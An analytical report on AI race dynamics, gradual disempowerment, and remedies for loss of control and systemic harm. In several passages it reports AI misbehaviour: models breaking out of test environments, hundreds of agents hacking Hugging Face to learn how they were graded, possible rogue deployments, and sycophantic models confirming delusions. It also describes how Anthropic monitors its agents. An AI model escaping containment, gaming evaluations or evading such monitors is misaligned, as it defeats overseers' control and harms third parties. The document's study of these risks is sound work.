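*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical blog Tech Trenches, raises the harder problem that no outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin. A rival can't base its own restraint on a pause it can't check. Amodei's first proposal in September was meant to address this by giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each company, and Anthropic has begun to grant such access. That would supply the information a game of trust requires, which is about precautions rather than capability.

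Companies that try to slow down together face legal obstacles. Six days after the September statements, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that an agreed slowdown would restrict improvements to the products they paid for. In Critch's story, antitrust law is one reason the boards never reach an agreement. Amodei accepted that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. There is good reason for antitrust law, since companies that agree to limit competition often do so at their customers' expense, as the pricing agents did.

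The American government has supported coordination without requiring it. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. In the two-firm example, the firms would promise to keep their checks but would not be fined for removing them.

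### What Trump and Xi agreed

American companies say that competition with China limits how far they can slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over Chinese ones, which is nearly the formula of Armstrong and colleagues. Qian quotes this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would be enough. Nobody she spoke to in Washington had a clear answer. American models have stayed ahead on tests of general capability, but each new sign of Chinese strength, relevant or not, revives the fear of losing.

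If she is right, a bigger lead may not make the leader more cautious, because it acts on the lead it thinks it has. In the two-team example, if A mistook its lead of 0.3 for 0.1, it would cut its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 70 to 90 per cent without B doing anything. Export controls could also lower A's safety, from 0.6 to 0.5, if they raised its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8.

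The two governments nevertheless agreed at a summit in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A White House fact sheet records steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline suits a game of trust better than a prisoner's dilemma, because it helps most when neither side wants a disaster but each might misread the other.

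The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which is broader and doesn't mention military operations.

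Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major operation. They would also have to decide how much a person must do to be "involved", because an officer who approves a machine's list of a thousand targets would presumably count.

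An unwritten promise may be enough to reassure both leaders if they already want people to make these decisions and doubt only each other's intentions, but it will do nothing if either sees an advantage in faster machines. The understanding also places no limit on the race to build more capable AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

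### Whether competition has already weakened safety

To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to know how long each company tested its models, and whether it tested them for less time when a rival was about to release something. No public record allows this comparison, so the evidence consists of reports from insiders and what the companies have written.

The most specific report is from the Financial Times, which wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check new models, down from months for earlier ones. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which could also explain part of the change.

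In a revised safety framework published the same month, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the decision and to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. This is good evidence that OpenAI expected a competitor's conduct to affect its own commitments, but not that it has used the exception.

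The need for money adds to the pressure to keep racing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November, nearly 20 per cent below its target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Infobae. OpenAI has not confirmed the report. Three days after proposing limits on superintelligence, Brockman reportedly told employees that revenue would now be the company's "north star". Four of OpenAI's computing contracts total about $710 billion over several years.

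Investors have not clearly punished caution, though. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after going public, and its shares rose about 7 per cent that morning. Funds that track a global index had to buy the stock the same day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay.

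## Whether institutions can still correct course once AI does their work

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause because people at both companies were still able to decide to stop and enforce that decision. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people will lose this ability as AI takes over the work of companies and governments. Nobody can observe that outcome yet, but researchers have measured parts of the shift of work to AI, and recent lawsuits, bans and rules show how institutions respond to harm while people still run them.

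### What an office loses with its staff

Suppose a benefits office employs 200 caseworkers, and a minister secretly orders it to reject valid claims to save money. The caseworkers can refuse, leak the order, strike or resign in public. They also know how the office normally treats claims, so they are likely to notice the change. If each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the order, the chance that at least one does so is

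1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

If AI handles the claims and only five managers remain, the chance drops to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. The automated office might have been faster and more accurate than the old one until the order arrived. Someone who checked only its decisions would not have noticed that it had lost a safeguard.

The calculation overstates the chance that at least one caseworker would refuse, because caseworkers share a boss and a fear of dismissal and may all stay silent. An AI system might also refuse an unlawful order. But 200 copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey, so the office would have one chance of a refusal instead of 200. Whoever controls the model's instructions or training could remove that chance.

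Automation can also make it harder to establish what went wrong. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that a court can cross-examine an official, who has a reputation to lose and may face punishment. A model can offer an explanation, but investigators cannot reliably confirm that it describes how the model reached its decision. An automated office is easier to investigate in one respect, because an inspector can run the same claim again with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes, which is impossible with a caseworker. This works only if the office kept records and the developer gives the inspector access.

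Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 shows what one insider can do. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Within days Amodei published his call for a slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

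Coxon didn't expose any wrongdoing. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in oversight, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Amodei might have published his essay even without Coxon's warning, but Coxon's inside knowledge and his departure before any of his shares vested probably made people take him more seriously. AI agents now do some of the work that researchers like him do, and they can't add weight to a warning by giving up shares.

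### How far Anthropic has handed over its own work

Anthropic has published more about this handover than most organisations. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and by September more than 90 per cent. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company doesn't define a "contribution" or say how much of the code goes into use without human edits.

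A better measure of the handover is who directs the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a scale for this in September, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but had full autonomy in none of it.

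To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude study how staff carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then rated each type of task, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If Claude misjudges how much people contribute, both steps could share that error, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how the company monitors them. Software checks every action before it happens. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now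 leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged. These figures imply that people review about one transcript in every one to two million this way. Engineers also supervise their own agents, but the company now relies on software to identify which work to check.

Competition is part of the reason. Anthropic told investors in a filing that using Claude internally speeds up development and strengthens its lead, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the same filing, it acknowledged that using AI to build more advanced AI could pose a considerable safety risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. Yet Anthropic also wants the world to have the option to pause.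 The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that if AI improved itself without human help, occasional alignment faults could multiply and become harder to understand until people lost control of the systems.

Anthropic hasn't replaced its people, however. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so more people could object or resign. The case shows how quickly a company under pressure can hand tasks to AI, but not that the company has lost the ability to take them back.

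### Jobs, and who learns the work

If employers in general were replacing people, employment figures should eventually show it. The studies published in 2026 disagree:

- **United States:** *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.
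- **France:** The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees.
- **Canada:** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

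The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports a larger shortfall in the United States, which has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The researchers who calculated the shortfall think it comes from jobs that were never filled rather than from layoffs, and they name AI only as a possible cause.

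None of these studies shows that employers have stopped needing people. But a fall in junior hiring could weaken human checks long before mass unemployment, because today's junior staff would later understand the work well enough to question it. If an office of 100 dismissed no one but stopped hiring, and 5 per cent of its remaining staff left each year, it would have 60 experienced people after ten years and 36 after twenty.

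Expertise seems to remain useful when AI does most of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 coding sessions, people typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. Employers therefore have a reason to keep experts, but each employer can leave training the next generation to others.

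### What people hand over in conversation

People can also keep their jobs but stop using their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's delusion, or a user let it make decisions across many parts of their life. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting that they had sent a message Claude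 wrote.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about society and culture or about health | about 5% each |
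| The same, in conversations about software | under 1% |

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because users who regret something may never return to say so.

The most important result for correcting course is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted distorted beliefs, but lower ratings when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted. A developer that relied on ratings to find faults would miss harm that users hadn't noticed.

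In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase. But the increase could also have occurred because people became more willing to confide in Claude, or because different people were leaving ratings.

AI models classified the conversations imperfectly, and the researchers saw single conversations instead of following people over months. The sample came from one company's consumer service and excluded workplace software, which is probably where an official would approve every AI recommendation unread. The study is good evidence that some individuals defer to AI in ways they later regret, but it doesn't measure how well an agency or a court can correct itself.

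### Seven ways democratic institutions could fail

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, deal with institutions directly. They describe government as a loop. Citizens send in demands, institutions turn them into decisions, and citizens respond to the results. Their draft of March 2026 lists seven ways in which AI could break this loop, and asks of each whether better alignment would help:

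| Failure | How it happens | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate contains fewer ways of framing a problem | Partly, but current alignment methods help to cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and agree with their users harden the users' views | Partly, but training for user satisfaction helps to cause it |
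| Congested bureaucracy | AI makes comments, appeals and complaints so cheap that officials can't read them all | No, because every submission may be honest and lawful |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs less to produce than to check | Only with the worst deceptions |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can verify why a system made its decisions | Partly, if researchers can make its explanations reliable |
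| Normative centralisation | Governments buy models that come with their developers' values | No, because the model is behaving as its developer intended |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less for work, taxes and defence | No |

Congestion is the clearest example of harm without misalignment. Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments a month and usually receives 800. If AI doubles the number of comments, 600 go unread each month, even if every one is sincere and well argued. The agency could use AI to sort them, but the sorting system would influence whom officials hear. The agency could also make commenting harder, but that would favour people with time and money.

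Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven failures are already visible to some degree, but their evidence is uneven. In January 2024, fake calls in President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters, which shows how easy deception has become. Their example of a congested office, however, is a flood of records requests that activists organised without advanced AI after the 2020 American election. It shows that the weakness exists, but not that AI has made it worse. The evidence for power concentration comes mainly from oil states and other historical cases.

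### Corrections so far

Institutions repeatedly acted against harm from AI in 2025 and 2026, usually after it had happened. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that was already in use. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December, after such apps had been in use for years.

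A late response can still work well. Deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures had spread through social media in Taiwan by 2024, when the government asked 447 randomly chosen citizens what to do. The resulting law made platforms liable for such advertisements, and they fell by 94 per cent within a year, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. (One of them, Audrey Tang, is a former Taiwanese digital minister.)

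Other corrections came after an incident but before any catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of a testing environment and entered real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring. OpenAI has since begun publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six cases, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

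Rules written in advance have been less secure. The amendment that created the EU's nudification ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Anthropic has dropped a pledge to halt development if it can't control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *They’re playing with our lives* (2026). After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, but that promise doesn't legally bind developers.

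The American government is a partial exception. A June 2026 executive order called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports one view that this amounts to licensing in practice. Whether or not the forced withdrawal was right, it showed that officials could still make a leading company switch off its best products.

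These cases are evidence that institutions are not yet helpless, and they fit Jedlička's criticism that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. But in every case people did the correcting, whether prosecutors who sued, citizens who deliberated or officials who gave orders. The cases are therefore weak evidence about institutions in which AI does most of that work. Most of them also involve harms with identifiable victims, whereas a slow loss of expertise has no identifiable victims who could sue.

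### Delegating a task and surrendering authority

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. Axios' *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

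Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Newsweek reported that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. All three companies compete for customers and public trust, so their leaders had reason to present themselves as the ones defending human control.

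Amodei's distinction is sound, but it depends on more than the type of decision. A self-driving car makes life-and-death decisions, yet its passenger can choose another destination and a regulator can take it off the road. People have only delegated a task if they can still notice a bad result, overrule the system and manage without it. Otherwise they have surrendered authority, even if they still legally have the final say.

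An institution that delegates its work to AI can give up control without anyone choosing to. A ministry might automate its forecasts, then its casework, then the audits of both, each time for a good reason and with a minister formally in charge. If the people who understood the old process have left by then, the minister can still order the ministry to stop using AI but may have nobody able to carry out the order.

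### A sign that influence is becoming irrecoverable

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that once human expertise falls below a certain level, no institution would choose to rebuild it, because that would mean spending money on people when AI could do the same work better. In his model, each crisis takes money and experts away from long-term work, and governments rely more on AI to compensate. His simulations reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. Those dates depend on his assumptions, as he has no measurements from a real government, but the possibility of such a threshold is a reason to measure how much human expertise institutions retain.

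A good indicator of whether an institution can still correct course is how long it would need to take a function back from AI, compared with how long the public could manage without that function. The share of work that AI does is a poor indicator, because people can delegate a great deal and still take it back. Suppose people on benefits can wait two weeks for a payment. If the office can return to human processing in three days, a minister who discovers a serious fault in the AI system can switch it off. If the return would take two months, the minister will probably leave the faulty system running.

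Institutions could measure how well they work without AI by switching it off in one office for a day and recording how many cases the staff complete and how many planted errors they catch. If one company's model proved faulty, switching to another company's could shorten the interruption, but this wouldn't help much if both models had the same fault or if nobody at the office could judge the replacement. People would be losing the ability to correct course if many essential services took longer to recover from the loss of their AI than the public could tolerate, and if recovery times kept growing despite efforts to shorten them.

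The most direct evidence that institutions can no longer correct course would be a government that had the legal power to shut down a harmful AI system and ordered it to stop, but withdrew the order because hospitals or payments would fail. One such case wouldn't prove much, since governments have also rescued banks they would have preferred to close. It would be far more worrying if such cases became common, and if governments then tried to reduce their dependence on AI and failed.

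## Whether the two kinds of risk need different remedies

Keeping the ability to switch AI off helps with both loss of control and systemic risk. A minister who can't do without an AI system can't switch it off, whether it deceives its users or harms the public while following its instructions. If every useful measure helped with both risks, the distinction between them would hardly matter in practice. One way to test this is to ask whether the checks experts use for loss of control would also catch a flash crash or a price cartel.

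### What an assessment of loss of control examines

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers the models the company had by 15 July. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, most of which answer one of three questions:

- **Could a model do serious harm in secret?** Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- **Is a model inclined to?** Anthropic considers faults it knows about and faults it may have missed, including some that might appear only in certain situations.
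- **Would safeguards stop it?** These include software that monitors the models' work, closed environments for testing, and reviews of the code they write.

The remaining claims are that Anthropic has thought of the right dangers and that nobody has deliberately built a hidden fault into a model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

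METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

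This kind of reassurance may not last. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being badly misaligned and a 1 per cent chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and its safeguards have a 50 per cent chance of failing. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05 per cent. If the next model has a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 2.5 per cent.

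Capabilities may be growing quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, that threshold is a pace of progress twice what it was before AI began to speed it up.

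Outside reviewers also depend on the companies they review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that access still depends on company policy and that reviewers fall far short of the independence expected of bank examiners.

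### What such an assessment would miss

Even if all eight of Anthropic's claims were certainly true, two shops could use the company's model to keep prices high, and two armies could use it to plan strikes faster than their leaders could talk. The model would still deserve its good rating in both cases, because that rating doesn't guarantee good outcomes when the model's users interact.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that no single withdrawal did much damage in their experiment with a shared electricity reserve, so testing the agents' responses one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The problem was visible in the level of the reserve. When the agents needed 20 per cent more than the reserve could replace, its level fell, on average, between the fifth and seventh rounds to below the point at which it refilled fastest. An operator watching that level could have told everyone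 to cut back.

The absence of bad news is also less reassuring about systemic harm than about loss of control. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found the report's evidence inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. That inference is reasonable because such an event would be conspicuous. Overcharging is much harder to notice, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence against collusion.

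An assessment of one company can't measure a race between companies. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. To tell whether competition caused the speed-up, METR would need similar figures from Anthropic's rivals and some record of who responded to whom. Even for loss of control, a low risk at each company can add up. If four companies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 8 per cent.

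Slow loss of influence may fall outside these assessments too. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's report on the four companies, notes that the report excludes indirect undermining of human control.

### Remedies aimed at interaction

Measures against systemic harm have to change how AI systems affect one another, so they often involve people other than the developer:

| Remedy | Who must act | Can one actor do it alone? |
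|---|---|---|
| Test many agents together | Developers, regulators and market operators | Partly: a developer can test copies of its own model, but a realistic test needs its rivals' models too |
| Limit the speed and size of automated actions | Exchanges, websites, grid operators and armed forces | Yes, where one body runs the whole system, but not between states |
| Keep a variety of models in use | Buyers, and a regulator that can see what they all use | Rarely, because one buyer hardly changes the mixture |
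| Identify agents and their owners | Developers, websites and standards bodies | A website can require it of its visitors, but wider use needs a common standard |
| Make companies liable for harm | Legislatures and courts | One country can, within its borders |
| Agree on mutual restraint | Rival companies or governments | No |

The electricity experiment is a good model for testing agents together. The researchers scored the state of the shared reserve rather than each agent's responses, and they checked that the agents could have saved it, since an unavoidable shortage shouldn't count against them.

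Testing agents together takes many more tests when the agents use different models. A market in which four sellers each choose one of ten models has 715 possible mixtures, and a market with ten sellers has 92,378. New model versions would soon make the results outdated. Testers can try only a sample, so regulators would also have to watch real markets.

Limits on automated actions, such as the trading halt in the flash crash, don't require anyone to predict which mixture will fail. But they work best if the operator knows who owns each agent. A website that allows each agent 100 requests a minute could receive 50,000 from a company that runs 500 agents. If every agent carried proof of its owner, the website could apply the limit to the company instead. That would help the small code-hosting sites that AI companies have overwhelmed with data-collecting programs. But some people have good reasons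 to use an agent anonymously, so it might be better for a trusted body to vouch for each agent without telling every site who owns it.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm and lets them choose how. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. They were responding to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In that case, both the victim and the responsible company were easy to identify.

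Liability can also resolve a social dilemma. In the two-firm example, a firm gained 1 by removing its checks. If it also had to pay its rival for the 3 that the rival lost, it would lose 2 overall and would keep its checks. Working out who owes what to whom is harder with hundreds of firms and millions of customers. Someone overcharged by $5 is unlikely to sue, so a regulator or a group of customers would have to.

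An agreement is the main option when no court has authority over everyone involved. Two governments could agree that their automated defences will wait a set time before responding to an attack, which would give leaders a chance to talk. Each would want proof that the other's software waits. A company's proposal to limit AI capability raises the same problem of proof, but a court could enforce a contract or a law on companies in its own country.

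Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, combine several of these remedies for one market. They imagine AI agents negotiating over copyrighted work on behalf of writers, artists and users, and expect the agents sometimes to collude, fight or fail to coordinate. Their plan has layers of legal rules, technical protocols and market-wide oversight. The proposal has no results yet, but combining the layers makes sense because a technical limit can act within seconds, while a regulator may need months to discover that prices are too high.

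### Where remedies conflict

Reducing one risk can increase another, most clearly when everyone adopts the same very well-aligned model. Suppose each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault. If a whole industry uses one model, there is a 1 per cent chance that every firm has the fault. If the firms are split equally among ten models, the chance that at least one model is faulty rises to about 10 per cent, but a single faulty model would affect only a tenth of the firms. The chance that at least half the firms are affected falls to about 1 in 40 million.

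Using a variety of models is therefore better when damage grows with the number of faulty systems, as it does in a market crash. It is worse when a single faulty system could cause a catastrophe, because using ten models instead of one raises the chance of that from 1 to 10 per cent. So people should want many models if they mainly fear crashes, and a few very safe ones if they mainly fear a single rogue AI.

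Some models are also much easier to make safe than others. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either a poorly protected private model or one that anyone can download. A regulator that welcomed such models to encourage variety might make markets steadier but also make terrorism easier. It could instead require several independent models to meet the same safety standard, but training them to pass the same tests might make them more alike.

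Using a variety of models isn't a complete answer to systemic harm either. Darius and colleagues say that both herding and tacit collusion could emerge when AI agents trade electricity. Different models might reduce the herding, but in the pricing experiments, mixing models didn't reliably stop collusion.

Cooperation creates another conflict. An agent that always cooperated with rivals would help two firms keep the human checks that benefit their customers, but it would also help them keep prices high at their customers' expense. A developer could train the agent to take outsiders' losses into account, but a seller would then earn less with it than with a rival developer's agent that gave those losses less weight. Unless the law required every seller's agent to meet the same standard, sellers would probably choose the rival's agent.

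Information that helps companies keep a safety agreement can also help them collude on prices. In the pricing experiments, agents colluded less when one of them knew less about past prices. But rivals who promise to take precautions must each be able to see that the other is keeping the promise. A sensible compromise would be to let companies inspect one another's safety measures, or have an outside auditor do it, and to share recent prices only with the regulator.

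Controls designed to stop rogue AI can also concentrate power. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Amodei's reply to a critic, in which he said he had argued in June for the government to have the power to block model releases. thezvi also criticises a draft bill from Anthropic for how much state law it would override. One national authority could stop a dangerous model faster than fifty states could, but if it favoured a friendly company or missed a danger, no state could step in.

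The danger is smaller if the authority can only stop things. An exchange that halts trading doesn't tell anyone what to buy, and it halts everyone under a rule published in advance. Similarly, a law could let a regulator suspend an AI system for 30 days and require a court's approval for any longer ban. The government could still gain some leverage by threatening to suspend the systems of companies that displeased it, but this power would be much safer than letting officials decide what goals a system should pursue.

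### Measures that help with both

Slower deployment gives people time to discover either kind of problem. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 decisions, and each office uses it for 100 decisions a day. A company that starts with one office will typically see the first mistake after about ten days, while one that starts with 1,000 offices can expect about 100 mistakes on the first day. A deceptive model might behave well during a short trial, but a longer trial gives investigators more chances to catch it.

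A trial at one company may miss systemic harm. Margins at German petrol stations rose only where both stations in a pair used pricing software, so a station that tried it alone might have noticed nothing. A regulator could ask for the software to be introduced in some towns before others and compare their prices. This would also be fairer than relying on one cautious company to wait while its rivals go ahead, because it would delay every seller in a town equally.

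Incident reporting helps with both risks too, if the rules cover both. Casper and his co-authors define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that some AI laws use similar thresholds to define a critical incident. Such thresholds suit an attack or a rogue system better than harm that many companies cause together. If 2,000 sellers each overcharged their customers by $1 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no seller would come near the $1 billion threshold.

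A better system would collect smaller incidents and near misses in a common format, and someone would have to look for patterns across companies. Ten banks might each report that a model had briefly recommended selling the same shares, and each might reasonably treat this as a minor error, but together the reports would be a warning of a crash. The reports could also show that one developer's models kept evading monitors at different customers. Companies are more likely to report near misses honestly if doing so doesn't expose them to a lawsuit, which is a reason to limit liability for early reports of harmless incidents.

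### Five cases compared

The table shows, for each of five kinds of harm, whether a system disobeyed its principal and whether changing one actor would have prevented the harm.

| Case | Did a system disobey its principal? | Would changing one actor have prevented it? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flash crash | No, the selling program followed its instructions | Probably, if that actor was the fund that started the sale, but not if it was one of the fast traders | Trading halts, and limits on large automated orders |
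| Price collusion | No, the sellers asked for profit | Often, if there are only two sellers, but neither wants to change | Monitoring of prices, limits on sharing data, and liability |
| A fished-out lake | Usually not, though some agents planned badly | No, if the others keep taking too much | An enforced quota, and agents that can plan ahead |
| A crisis between states | Not necessarily | Sometimes, but a government that holds back may fear defeat | Agreements that both can check, a hotline, and slower automated responses |
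| A deceptive model in a company | Yes | Yes, if the company finds out in time | Alignment research, monitoring, and limits on what the model can access |

The two tests classify some cases differently. One actor could probably have prevented the flash crash, although no program violated its instructions. Price collusion between two sellers is similar, because either could end it by competing. The first test is more useful for judging whether an assessment like Anthropic's would find the problem, and the second for judging who could fix it.

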